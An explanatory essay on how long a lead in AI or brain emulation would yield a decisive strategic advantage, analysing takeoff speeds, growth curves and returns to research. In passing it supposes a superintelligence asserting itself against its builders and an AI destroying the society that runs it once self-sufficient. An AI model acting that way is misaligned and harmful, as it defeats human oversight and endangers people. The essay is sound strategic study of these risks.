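# How Long a Technological Lead Would Give a Decisive Strategic Advantage

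## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and how is a lead measured?

A project, meaning any company, state or coalition that develops a technology as one unit, has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages over all rivals are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The question of whether a lead would give such an advantage arises most sharply for artificial intelligence at or above the human level and for brain emulation, software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's mental work.

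The concept has moved from philosophy into policy debates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects advanced AI to produce new weapons of mass destruction, as well as cyberattacks that could disable a rival's means of retaliation. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid enough burst of progress "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers such an outcome less likely than do advocates of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. They disagree partly because nobody yet has the relevant facts about weapons and research, and partly because "months ahead" can mean several different things.

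### Having the advantage and using it

Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on what rivals have at the time, as well as on what the technology can do. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough now. *Against racing to AGI* applies the same idea to competing AI projects, arguing that a very advanced system could plausibly overpower competitors who have only today's AI, yet fail against competitors whose systems are slightly behind it.

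Domination also requires more than the ability to ruin every other state. A state that would itself be ruined in return could threaten the world but not rule it. The EA Forum entry suggests that domination may require safety from both existing and future attacks.

The advantage must also belong to a particular party. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's chapter, notes that the copies of one AI program could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because many different parties might control the copies. She adds that this is usual for new technologies.

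A project with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, that agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. His examples include a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a "transcending upload", a human mind moved onto a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. A project with a large enough lead could form a singleton by using its superiority to stop others from catching up. A singleton could also arise without anyone ever holding a decisive strategic advantage, for instance if one self-enforcing moral code spread everywhere.

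The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could decline to use it to take over the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a human project that has the power to take over the world but instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he adds that a holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

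The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 is the most common historical test case, and it shows how hard it is to tell whether a country lacked a decisive advantage or had one and didn't use it. One reader discussing Grace's notes thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replenishing its stock. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941–42, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that an artificial system would not be held back by many of the things that restrain people in such a position, such as their reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

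Bostrom defines takeoff as the transition from roughly human-level to strongly superhuman machine intelligence. He calls it fast if it lasts hours, days or weeks and slow if it lasts many years or decades, and he uses that speed to draw conclusions about how many projects would still be competing at the end. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson instead measures takeoff from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He predicts that this will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI following within a year. Davidson's three years are mostly over before takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins, so the two writers' figures are not directly comparable.

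### Why the first owner of a brain emulation might research faster

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave essentially like the original. They use "simulation" for a model that mimics only the outward results and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal chain of causes. They suppose that a complete record of the brain's parts, together with the local rules for how each part changes, would be enough to build an emulation without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. They called the technology theoretical in 2008, and it is still theoretical.

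The important property of software in a research race is that it can be copied. A project that has emulated one good engineer can run as many copies as it can find computers for. Bostrom distinguishes the gain from more computers, which let more copies work at once, from the gain from faster computers, which let each copy think faster. Because a brain does so much of its work in parallel, spreading one emulation over more processors should also speed it up. In the short term, doubling spending would roughly double the number of copies. A million dollars could pay for thousands of copies of a program that runs on a personal computer, but running more copies of one that fills a supercomputer would cost far more.

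A project that alone had mastered emulation might also pay less for its hardware, but only until rivals had emulations of their own. Bostrom expects competing owners to bid up the price of computing until one more copy costs about as much as it earns.

Suppose a project runs 1,000 copies of a researcher at ten times human speed. In one calendar year they do 10,000 researcher-years of work. Technology would not necessarily advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments, factories and field tests also take time. The relevant measure for a lead is the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster research advances than it would with human researchers alone. This factor may be far smaller than the growth in the workforce.

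Human-level AI could multiply the number of researchers in the same way as emulations, but without some of their handicaps. For example, Bostrom notes that emulations would inherit some of the memory limits of the people they copy. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of AI researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

### Three meanings of "six months ahead"

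The most literal meaning of "project A is six months ahead of project B" is that B will need six months of calendar time to reach A's current position. This clock-time lead is a forecast, and it is easy to confuse with a lead measured from past milestones. If A passed a milestone in January and B passed it in July, then A was six months ahead in January. Whether B will need another six months to reach A's July position depends on what B can copy, buy or speed up in the meantime.

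A capability gap is the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's at one moment. A six-month lead can correspond to almost any ratio, depending on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles once a year, a project six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability, a gap of 1.4. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead is a gap of 64. In his review, Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. While they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Both descriptions are correct, but reporting only one can make the lead sound steady or alarming, depending on which is chosen.

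The third reading expresses the lead in years of progress at the ordinary human pace. This is the progress-equivalent lead, and the simplest way to get it is to multiply:

**progress-equivalent lead = acceleration factor × clock-time lead**

Six months of research at 10 times the human pace equals 5 years of ordinary progress, and at 100 times the human pace it equals 50 years.

| Clock-time lead | Worth at 10 times the human pace | Worth at 100 times |
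|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 8 years 4 months |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

Kokotajlo uses the conversion in reverse. He judges that a 30-year lead would have been decisive during and after the Industrial Revolution, and he assumes a future that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. Dividing 30 years by those factors, he thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Elsewhere in the essay he equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his own factors give 5 to 50 years. Six months would equal 30 years of that progress only if the future ran 60 times faster.

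Aschenbrenner's figures allow a comparison of all three measures. He equates a decade of algorithmic progress with more than five orders of magnitude, a factor of over 100,000. If a decade's progress takes exactly one year and growth is steady, a clock-time lead of six months is a progress-equivalent lead of five years and a capability gap of a factor of about 300. That gap is in algorithmic efficiency, and how much it would help in a conflict is a separate question. Progress-equivalent leads also depend on the baseline. Aschenbrenner counts years of recent AI progress, while Kokotajlo counts years of general technological progress since the Industrial Revolution, so five years of one may not give the same advantage as five years of the other.

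The multiplication assumes that the clock-time lead stays at six months while progress speeds up. This would happen if, for example, each project worked at the ordinary pace until it built its own emulations, and ten times faster from then on. If A builds its emulations six months before B, it will have made 5 years of ordinary progress by the time B builds its own. Both then run at the same speed, so B stays six months behind on the calendar. But if B had sped up on the same day as A, perhaps because A was selling access to its emulations, B would have covered the original six months of ordinary progress in 18 days. Kokotajlo came to regard his own handling of this point as a serious mistake.

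### What the answer depends on

Let G(t) be the capability gap at time t, G* the smallest gap that would suffice for domination, and T the time the leader needs to turn its superiority into control. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if G(t) reaches G* and stays at or above it for at least T. This is a simplification, since capability is not a single number and a project can lead in one field while trailing in another. But it separates the factors that determine G(t), which are the starting lead, growth and copying, from the threshold that G(t) must reach.

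There is more historical evidence on the starting lead than on other kinds of lead. According to Grace's summary of the technology races Bostrom collected, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project.

A six-month lead will produce very different gaps in capability depending on how capability grows. Growth may be exponential, with every doubling taking the same time, or faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) further distinguishes faster-than-exponential growth that approaches infinity at a definite date from growth that eventually exceeds any exponential but remains finite at every date.

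Diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances to rivals by publication, sale, hiring, espionage or imitation, works against growth. The copying rate is the share of the remaining gap that a follower closes in a year by these means. At a rate of one half, a follower would have half the gap left after one year and a quarter after two, if the leader stood still. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) lists published papers, released code and the movement of staff as channels of diffusion. He also notes that copying an idea and putting it to work takes time and effort, so the originator may have a period of effective monopoly even when nothing is secret.

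Estimates of the gap required differ the most, because they depend on how attack compares with defence. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala argues that an AI needs an offensive capability that overcomes humanity's defences, and that a fairly small edge in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, might be enough where attack is easier than defence. *Against racing to AGI* describes a contrasting view, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. On that view, only a swift and very substantial lead, large enough to undermine an adversary's nuclear deterrent, would be enough.

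Finally, the lead must last long enough for the leader to act. Sotala observes that an AI dependent on power stations run by people could not safely destroy the society that runs them until it could build and run its own. Rivals may act before then, and *Against racing to AGI* expects that states afraid of being left behind might turn to sabotage or even missile strikes on the leader. The school of thought described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* holds that beyond some point a leader could maintain its advantage indefinitely. A leader in that position could take as long as it liked, but any other would have to finish while the gap was still wide enough.

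## What does Bostrom infer from the speed of takeoff?

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future, or whether many projects would advance together. Bostrom begins by comparing the length of a takeoff with the usual time gap between competing projects.

A takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline, meaning the general ability of a representative adult with the information and technical aids available in a developed country in 2014. It ends at strong superintelligence, a level vastly above humanity's combined intellect in 2014. Suppose a takeoff lasts D months and the leader starts L months before its nearest rival. The leader finishes at month D and the rival starts at month L, so the takeoffs overlap only if D is greater than L.

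### Three speeds

Bostrom thinks that in a fast takeoff, which lasts weeks at most, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had started. In a slow takeoff, which lasts many years or decades, several projects could go through it at once. They would all gain enormously in capability, but none would ever be far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. In a takeoff of moderate speed, the projects might or might not overlap.

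Bostrom estimates from past technology races that competing projects are usually a few months to a few years apart. He accepts that globalisation and surveillance may shorten these leads, but he doesn't expect them to disappear unless projects deliberately coordinate. Some projects will have better staff or stumble on better ideas. A rival that has chosen a worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can closely monitor the leader. One reader of Grace's notes questioned this, arguing that a government with good enough surveillance could simply run the leader's code. Another reader replied that the code might suit only the leader's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose.

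Bostrom notes that if completion dates follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between first and second place shrinks very slowly as the number of projects grows. If the standard deviation is one year, the expected gap is about eight months with five projects, a little over six months with ten, and still more than four months with a hundred. The actual gap could be much shorter than the average. With ten projects, the first two would come within a month of each other about one time in eight. Bostrom's claim that the first project would almost certainly complete its takeoff before any other project began its own is therefore safer for a takeoff lasting days than for one lasting several weeks.

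In chapter 4, Bostrom defines the categories slightly differently. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. His focus there is how people could respond. In a fast takeoff, they could do little beyond carrying out plans made in advance. In a moderate one, they could use existing institutions but would have no time to build new ones. In a slow one, they could negotiate treaties and train new experts. An eight-year takeoff would be moderate by the standard of chapter 4 and probably slow by that of chapter 5. For the contest between projects, whether a takeoff is called moderate or slow matters less than how D compares with L.

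### A six-month lead at each speed

Suppose project A reaches the human baseline on 1 January of year 1, and project B follows the same path six months later. Suppose also, for illustration, that strong superintelligence is a million times the human baseline and that capability grows at a constant percentage rate. If the takeoffs overlap, A will be 1,000,000^(L/D) times as capable as B when A finishes, where L is the length of A's lead and D is the duration of each takeoff.

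| Length of takeoff | A reaches strong superintelligence | B's position on that day | Capability gap on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 8 January, year 1 | Almost six months short of the human baseline | More than 1,000,000 |
| One year | 1 January, year 2 | Halfway through its takeoff | 1,000 |
| Twenty years | 1 January, year 21 | Six months from the end | 1.4 |

In the one-week case, A has a strong superintelligence for nearly six months before B has a machine equal to one person. In the twenty-year case, A's lead is one-fortieth of the takeoff, and A is never more than about 40% ahead. The figure of a million is arbitrary. If strong superintelligence were only a thousand times the human baseline, the gap would be a factor of about 32 in the one-year case and 1.2 in the twenty-year case, so the same six-month lead would still produce very different gaps.

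### Why overlapping takeoffs may not save the rival

Bostrom thinks a rival's safety depends on whether it is close behind when the leader finishes its takeoff, not merely on whether its own takeoff has begun. If growth starts slowly and then speeds up, the distance between projects will tend to widen, like the distance between two cyclists when the first starts down the far side of a hill.

Bostrom gives an example in which one project has a six-month lead over another and takeoff lasts a year. Each project takes nine months to get from the human baseline to what he calls the crossover, the point after which the system's own work, rather than work by others, drives most of its further improvement. Each then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leading project finishes at month 12. The second project, which started at month 6, reaches the crossover at month 15, three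 months after the leader has finished, and reaches strong superintelligence at month 18. Bostrom concludes that the leading project would have a decisive strategic advantage and could make its lead permanent by disabling its competitors.

The same reasoning works for other durations. Let S be the length of the slow stage and F the length of the fast stage after the crossover. A finishes at S + F, and B reaches the crossover at L + S. A therefore finishes before B reaches the crossover whenever F is shorter than L, however long S is. A ten-year takeoff would give A the same three-month margin if the first nine years and nine months were slow and the last three months fast. A long takeoff protects rivals only if its final stage is also long, so the comparison of three speeds is less reassuring than it first seems.

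If the stages were reversed in length, with three months before the crossover and nine after it, B would cross at month 9 and have three months of self-driven improvement before A finished. A might still be far ahead, but the example would no longer show that it had finished before B's rapid growth began. Bostrom calls his own version "a serious possibility" because he expects growth to be especially explosive just after the crossover. He bases this expectation on an equation that divides the effort spent on improving a system by the difficulty of improving it.

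### What the argument assumes

The timelines assume that B repeats A's progress after a fixed delay. B might find a better method and catch up, or a worse one and fall further behind. There is also a reason to expect B to catch up somewhat before the crossover. Grace observes that at this stage most of a project's improvement still comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate. B would share in some of that progress. In Bostrom's example, A could lose up to half its lead and still finish by the time B reached the crossover. If B were only four months behind at the crossover, A would finish one month before B reached it. If B were two months behind, it would already have a month of self-driven improvement by the time A finished.

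A must also keep its work from being stolen or stopped. *Superintelligence* suggests that a small group could keep a moderate takeoff secret, but that intelligence agencies would probably watch promising private projects if they already saw an intelligence explosion as a matter of national security. The host government might then nationalise the leading project, which would change who held the lead but not necessarily reduce it. A foreign government might destroy the system or steal it, and theft could remove the lead altogether. Bostrom notes that an AI could be especially easy to steal because it would fit on a portable memory device. However, an AI that did its own research would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. A fast takeoff would leave outsiders almost no time to react, but they could still intervene beforehand if they thought a project was close to success.

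Finally, Bostrom infers A's power from its intelligence. He defines strong superintelligence by comparison with humanity in 2014, which is a reasonable stand-in for A's opponents if the takeoff lasts a week. If it lasts twenty years, A's opponents would have machines almost as good as its own, and A might not be able to defeat them even if it exceeded the humanity of 2014.

Designing a technology is different from building it, even against much less capable opponents. Bostrom accepts in a note that a superintelligence's advantage in technological research may depend on access to laboratory equipment, to the extent that modelling cannot replace experiments. Elsewhere in the book he writes that a project controlling the first superintelligence would "probably" have a decisive strategic advantage, which is more cautious than his conclusion about the six-month lead. That claim also covers only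 a project that controls its superintelligence, and he thinks a superintelligence might assert itself against the project that built it. In that case, being first would not give the project's owners power over anyone.

### Grace's doubts about a fast takeoff

Few people believe that a single AI project will dictate the future, but Grace points out that they often disagree with Bostrom's chapter 4 rather than chapter 5. They doubt that any project will become more capable than the whole world in less than a month, but they could still accept that a project which did so would dominate. Kokotajlo had likewise often heard people dismiss as very unrealistic the idea of one project undergoing an intelligence explosion by itself.

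Bostrom admits that nothing in history resembles a fast or moderate takeoff. The nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took at least decades. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, though possible. He expects people to put more effort into improving AI once it reaches the human level, and the AI to add its own effort as it becomes more capable. He also thinks improvement may not become much harder along the way.

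Grace sets this argument out in numbered steps in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes on chapter 4, and says she doesn't think it holds. Even if effort increases and improvement gets no harder at the human level, the argument seems to need three further assumptions. The first is that effort stays high relative to difficulty until the crossover. The second is that this ratio is enough to produce explosive growth before the crossover, or else that the crossover is already close. The third is that improvement doesn't become much harder between the crossover and superintelligence. She finds the second the most controversial.

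She uses the example of Google to show how far away a crossover could be. If the company made searching 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, it would save 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement would arrive only slightly sooner. To benefit much from its own products, Google would have to supply a far larger share of what its employees need. An AI that can do AI research could be closer to the crossover, since research is a large part of what an AI project does, but the project would still depend on outsiders for chips and electricity.

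Grace also looked for evidence that extra money and attention speed up a technology's progress, choosing renewable energy as her case before knowing what she would find. Government funding rose steeply after the oil crisis of 1979, but she saw surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. This is a single case, and energy equipment may respond to money differently from software. Still, it counts against assuming that a surge of interest in human-level AI would make it improve much faster.

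Another objection concerns gains that Bostrom expects to be available at about the human level, such as letting an AI read the whole internet. One reader of Grace's notes doubted that anyone would build a human-level AI that could read very fast but had not already read most of the internet. Current practice supports this objection, since developers train language models on huge amounts of online text long before the models match people at most work. The objection removes one possible cause of a sudden jump, but an AI might still cause one by speeding up its own research.

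### If the leader sells its system

The argument from speed also assumes that the leader keeps its best system to itself, since no single party has the advantage if many have copies of the AI. Grace questions whether the leader would do this. She suggests that someone who alone had invented writing could reasonably have seen it as a way to speed up their own progress and take power, but probably should not have hoarded it. An AI company might similarly sell versions of its system to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. Its AI would then have taken over the world in one sense, but it would be acting on behalf of much of society. Grace doubts that companies will find it hard to choose between selling and hoarding, because she expects one to be obviously better in the circumstances.

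The speed of takeoff would affect whether A does better to sell access to its system or keep it to itself. In a one-week takeoff, A would hardly have time to find customers. Over twenty years, refusing to sell would mean giving up an enormous income that could pay for further research. In Bostrom's one-year example, A would spend nine months with a system at or above the human level that was not yet improving itself rapidly. If A sold access during those months, B could use the system to speed up its own work and might no longer be six months behind at the crossover. Paul Christiano, who wrote a guest reply for Grace's notes, thinks small groups with a new technology usually do sell or lease it.

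### Bostrom's later view

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when launching a superintelligence would be best for people now alive. In the main text, he neither repeats nor withdraws the argument of chapter 5. He uses a single launch date to keep his models simple, but acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, only a gradual process of improvement and adoption. He still treats a single dominant developer as a possibility, alongside competition among several.

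Bostrom writes that it is currently unclear which project is ahead and that any lead amounts to a small number of months, which is at the short end of the range he took from history in 2014. He suggests that a leader could use some or all of its lead to pause for extra safety work, and notes that the pause would end once a competitor caught up.

In his earlier example, if A paused for two months before the crossover, it would reach strong superintelligence at month 14, one month before B's crossover. If A paused for four months, it would finish at month 16, when B would have been improving itself for a month.

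## How does the shape of growth change what a lag is worth?

Bostrom's timelines divide a takeoff into a slow stage and a fast one. A full growth curve is more informative, because it gives the capability gap at every date. Suppose projects A and B follow the same curve, but B starts later by a lag of length L and copies nothing from A. If A's capability at time t is f(t), then B's is f(t − L), and the gap is:

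**G(t) = f(t) / f(t − L)**

Since L never changes, any widening or narrowing of the gap comes from the shape of the curve.

### Four growth curves

Under linear growth, capability rises by the same amount every month. If A and B both start from zero and B starts L months later, the ratio of A's capability to B's is t / (t − L), where t is the number of months since A started. This ratio falls towards 1 over time. With a six-month lag, A is twice as capable as B after one year but only 5% more capable after ten. The absolute difference between them stays the same, but it matters less as both projects grow.

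Under exponential growth at rate g, the gap between a leader and a rival that lags by L is the ratio e^(gt) / e^(g(t − L)) = e^(gL). This doesn't depend on the date t, so the gap stays constant as long as the lag does. If capability doubles every 18 months, a leader with a six-month lead is always about 1.26 times as capable as its rival.

A simple example of faster-than-exponential growth is f(t) = 1 / (T − t), which becomes infinite at date T. The gap is then 1 + L / (T − t). With a six-month lag, the gap one year before T is 1.5. One month before T it is 7, and one day before T it is more than 180. The gap also widens without limit when capability never becomes infinite, as long as doubling times keep shrinking towards zero.

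If growth speeds up in this way and then reaches a ceiling, A pulls away during the acceleration and stops at the ceiling, where B later catches up. Without the acceleration, the gap between them would not widen. On an S-shaped logistic curve, for example, growth starts out exponential and then slows down, so the gap starts near e^(gL) and only shrinks.

All these ratios depend on the unit of measurement. A reader of Grace's *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a faster computer is smarter by a multiple, because it can calculate that many times more square roots in the same time, or by a fixed amount, because it can forecast the weather some number of days further ahead. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds one day to a forecast. Exponential growth in computing power then extends forecasts only linearly, and a rival that always has 80% of the leader's computing power can forecast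 almost as far ahead. The examples below measure capability by the amount of research a system can do, a sensible unit for a research race.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's expectation of explosive growth after the crossover rests on an equation from *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

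Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the system itself, the project that owns it, and the rest of the world. The crossover is the point at which the system starts to contribute more than the other two combined.

Bostrom first considers a system that supplies all the effort to improve itself while recalcitrance stays constant. A system twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort and improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential. The ratio between the intelligence of two such projects therefore stays constant, but it could be enormous, since Bostrom thinks the doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios. Even with one doubling a week, a project with a six-month lead would be about 67 million times as intelligent as its rival.

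In Bostrom's second example, recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort c, and capability I doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capability, so Bostrom sets recalcitrance to 1/I. Dividing c by 1/I gives a growth of cI. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals c, and from then on growth is (c + I)I.

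This equation has an exact solution. Let x be capability as a multiple of its level at the crossover, and t the number of months since then:

**x = u / (1 − u), where u = 2^(t/18 − 1)**

At the crossover, u is one half and x is 1. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the two after that take 4.7 and 2.7 months. The system reaches 1,000 times its crossover level less than a day before month 18, when u reaches 1 and the formula gives infinite capability. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration and says growth would depart from the formula as the system approached the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

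### A lag in Bostrom's example

Suppose B follows this curve some time behind A. The table gives B's position on the day A reaches 1,000 times its crossover level. The last column shows what the gap would be if capability had kept doubling every 18 months.

| B's lag | B's capability, as a multiple of its crossover level | Capability gap | Gap with a constant 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
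| 1 week | 101 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 1 month | 25 | 40 | 1.04 |
| 3 months | 8.1 | 124 | 1.12 |
| 6 months | 3.8 | 261 | 1.26 |

In Bostrom's chapter 5 example, a rival six months behind had not reached the crossover when the leader finished. Here B has been improving itself for almost a year since passing the crossover, but A is still 261 times as capable.

Almost all of this gap opens at the end. With a six-month lag, A's system is 1.26 times as capable as B's when A reaches the crossover, 1.7 times as capable six months later, and 2.3 times as capable after a year. The ratio is still only 7.9 at month 17, but it then rises to 261 in less than a month. If B's managers compared the two systems at month 12, they might reasonably conclude that they were still competitive.

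The calculation assumes that B receives the same outside effort as A at each stage. Bostrom thinks public success might draw other powers into the field, and some of their effort may go to competitors. If A's progress alarmed B's backers into spending more, B would move up the curve faster than A did.

### When both projects reach the same ceiling

Now suppose that neither system can exceed 1,000 times its crossover level. A reaches that ceiling just before month 18 and stops improving. B follows the same path and reaches it one lag later, or sooner if it learns from A. A is therefore alone at the ceiling for at most the length of its original lead, however large the capability gap was when it got there.

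But B does not close the gap evenly. With a six-month lag, A is still 124 times as capable as B three months after reaching the ceiling, 40 times as capable after five months, and about 10 times as capable a week before B catches up. A's lead would be at least 100-fold for about three and a half months in total, which is how long A would have to act if a lead of that size were enough for domination.

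Brain emulation could produce growth of this kind. Bostrom thinks the first emulation would be hard to build because it requires advanced scanning and image interpretation, possibly with hundreds of machines working in parallel. Improving an existing emulation would be mostly a software problem. Programmers could speed up the code or experiment with adding neurons to parts of the cortex. Recalcitrance would therefore fall sharply after the first success. It might rise again once programmers had found the easiest improvements, or if emulations and their supporters secured laws against copying or experimenting on them. A's lead could grow rapidly while improvements were easy and shrink afterward.

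### Returns to research effort

Bostrom chose his recalcitrance curves for illustration. Later researchers have tried to estimate from data whether AI research would accelerate once AI systems did all of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues summarise this work in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors' algorithms, data and training methods without needing better hardware.

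The central quantity is r, the return to research effort. If research effort grows steadily by 1% a year, r is roughly the percentage by which software eventually improves each year. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also increases research effort, because the same computers can run more or better AI researchers. If r is above 1, software improves faster than research effort was growing, which makes effort grow faster too.

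The value of r therefore determines which growth curve the projects follow:

- When r is below 1, good ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Progress slows, and the gap between A and B falls towards 1, as it does under linear growth.
- When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the gap stays the same.
- When r is above 1, growth accelerates and the gap widens for as long as r remains above 1.

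Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks.

To see what a lead is worth at these values, suppose that the first doubling of software after full automation takes 7.5 months, as in Bostrom's example, and that twice the workforce does research twice as fast. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice the workforce is doing it, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. The table gives the gap between the leader and a project six months behind when the leader has improved a thousandfold.

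| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Leader's time to improve a thousandfold | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 15 years 3 months | 1.1 |
| 1 | The same | 6 years 3 months | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years 11 months | 4.3 |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 2 years 2 months | 59 |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates all imply acceleration, but the same six-month lead gives a gap of 4.3 at one end of their range and 59 at the other. An r above 1 is therefore not enough to show that a lead of months would be decisive.

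Bostrom's falling-recalcitrance example gives a still larger gap, 261, because he assumes that a constant research effort produces a constant percentage improvement forever. This rules out diminishing returns, which no finite value of r can do. He based the assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per dollar, combined with advances in software. But Chan and colleagues point out that keeping up the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required substantially more research labour over time. If engineers needed a growing effort to sustain Moore's law, recalcitrance was not falling as fast as Bostrom's example requires. The 261 is better read as the result of conditions very favourable to the leader.

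Duplicated work would reduce the gap further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a "stepping-on-toes parameter" to measure how much parallel researchers repeat one another's work. When it is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. At one half, twice the workforce does research only 41% faster. Even if r is still 1.9, each doubling is then only 15% shorter than the last, and the gap in the final row falls from 59 to about 8. Forecasters who agree on r could therefore still disagree widely about what a lead is worth.

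The estimates of r are also uncertain. Chan and colleagues say the estimates rely on limited data and simplified models. Better estimates would require AI companies to reveal how they divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. The historical estimates may also be too high. AI companies were buying many more computers while their software improved, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra experiments those computers allowed. If so, crediting all of it to researchers would exaggerate r.

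### Experiments, human tasks and training time

A software explosion takes place on roughly fixed hardware, so its growth depends on whether researchers can make progress without many more experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI developers can substitute labour for computing power in research, and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a larger AI workforce could make up for a shortage of computing power. Their other model accounts for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest AI systems, and there the two are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra computing power.

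If the second model is right, the gap will stop widening however many AI researchers A can run. With a fixed stock of computers and diminishing returns, progress would slow and the gap would shrink towards 1. If the stock grew exponentially, the gap would become constant. Whitfill and Wu caution that their data on research computing and wages are limited.

Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how much researchers can learn from small experiments about what works in the largest systems. Such experiments may reveal little, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might get better at it with more research. This is probably the most important disagreement about the shape of growth, because it concerns whether software progress can accelerate by itself at all.

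Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets each computer do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so extra work on one cannot fully make up for a lack of work on another. A million AI programmers would help little if they all had to wait for a few people to choose the next experiment.

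A project that automated its last human-only tasks six months before its rival could therefore gain more than one that was six months ahead only in efficiency, because it would already be accelerating while the rival still had to wait for staff to do those tasks. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but they know of no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. They also judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

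The time needed for training may limit how fast capability can grow. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more. In Bostrom's example, A goes from 25 times its crossover level to 1,000 times in the final month, and it could not do this if each improvement required a new three-month run. Developers can improve a model after its main training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much these methods can speed up growth. If long runs remained necessary, capability would rise in steps. A six-month lead would then be worth about two steps, and the gap would depend on how much A gained from each one.

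Growth might also differ between fields. An AI agent can change AI software, test the result quickly, and learn from it. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend more on slow and expensive feedback from the physical world. A could therefore have an enormous lead in AI research and a small one in biology.

### How far software could improve

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a report by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill at the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the classic feedback loop in AI software from loops that also involve hardware. It considers both whether progress would accelerate and how far it could go before reaching effective physical limits. These limits matter for a lead because low ones would stop A before it had pulled far ahead.

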